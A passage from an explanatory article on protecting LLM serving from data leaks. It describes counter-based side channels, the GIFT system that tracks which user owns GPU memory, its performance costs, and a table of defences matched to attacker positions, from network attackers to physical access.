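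Blocking access to performance counters is easier. It stops TranScope and weakens attacks that guess the content of an image, and the main drawback is that developers can't use the counters to tune their programs. But GATEBLEED still works because it needs only a clock. Azam Ghanbari, one of its discoverers, told ITPro that the program they used to monitor the accelerator "requires no permissions".

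### Tracking each user's data inside the GPU

GIFT, a research system from August 2026, aims to stop bugs in serving software from mixing up users' data. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program. They used a known bug to make it reuse the first user's stored data for everyone. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves, the model greeted both as Alice.

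GIFT puts a small trusted program, the monitor, between the serving software and the GPU. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with the user's key. The serving software schedules the work but handles only encrypted data. The monitor decrypts the tokens, sends them to the GPU and records which user owns each region of GPU memory. Before starting any GPU program, the monitor checks whether the program would combine two users' data, and blocks it if so.

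Tracking every number separately would be far too slow. Shi and colleagues instead worked out in advance how each type of GPU program moves data, and they track whole rows. For a simple operation on a table with *B* rows and *H* columns, this reduces the number of tracking steps:

7 × *B* × *H* → 2 × *B* + 1

With 32 rows of 4,096 numbers, the total falls from 917,504 steps to 65. The CPU does these checks while the GPU is busy with earlier work, so they add little delay.

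GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 5%. A version that also uses confidential computing, to protect against the cloud provider, reduced it by up to 7%, or 10.7% when a small model drafted text for a larger one to check. An operator would need about 5% more GPUs to offset the 5% loss and about 12% more to offset the 10.7% loss.

Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, so GIFT doesn't protect against attackers who time the GPU. But parts of its design should help with some leaks. Leftover prompts in the serving software's memory would be unreadable without the user's key, and the tokenizer that TDXRay observed would no longer run on the server. Because each piece of private data can have only one owner, users couldn't share cached prompts. This would remove the timing difference that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, but the operator would lose the time that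 sharing saves.

Adopting GIFT also takes work. Developers have to write and check rules for each new type of GPU program partly by hand, and some programs aren't available for inspection.

### Matching the measure to the attacker

None of these measures protects a cloud customer from the provider. Confidential virtual machines are the main technical defence, but they have also needed fixes. *SKYFALL*, an attack from November 2026, lets privileged software on an AMD server read data inside these machines. The table lists the most useful steps for each attacker position, assuming everyone installs updates promptly.

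| Attacker's position | Hospital running its own model | Cloud customer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the network | Keep the model off the public internet and separate users' cached prompts | Separate users' cached prompts, and pad replies that depend on private records | Do the same for its own AI services, and consider tracking data as GIFT does |
| Ordinary program on the same machine | Run nothing else on the model's server, and block access to counters | Rent dedicated cores and a whole GPU, or a dedicated server for very sensitive data | Give customers separate cores, clear state at every switch and keep customers' memory out of the hypervisor's reach |
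| Control of the host | Limit administrator accounts and delete logged prompts | Use a confidential virtual machine and check its attestation | Offer confidential virtual machines and restrict staff access |
| Physical access | Lock the server room and record visits | Choose a provider with guarded buildings, since encryption alone won't stop TEE.fail | Guard the building, inspect servers after maintenance and certify which machines it owns |
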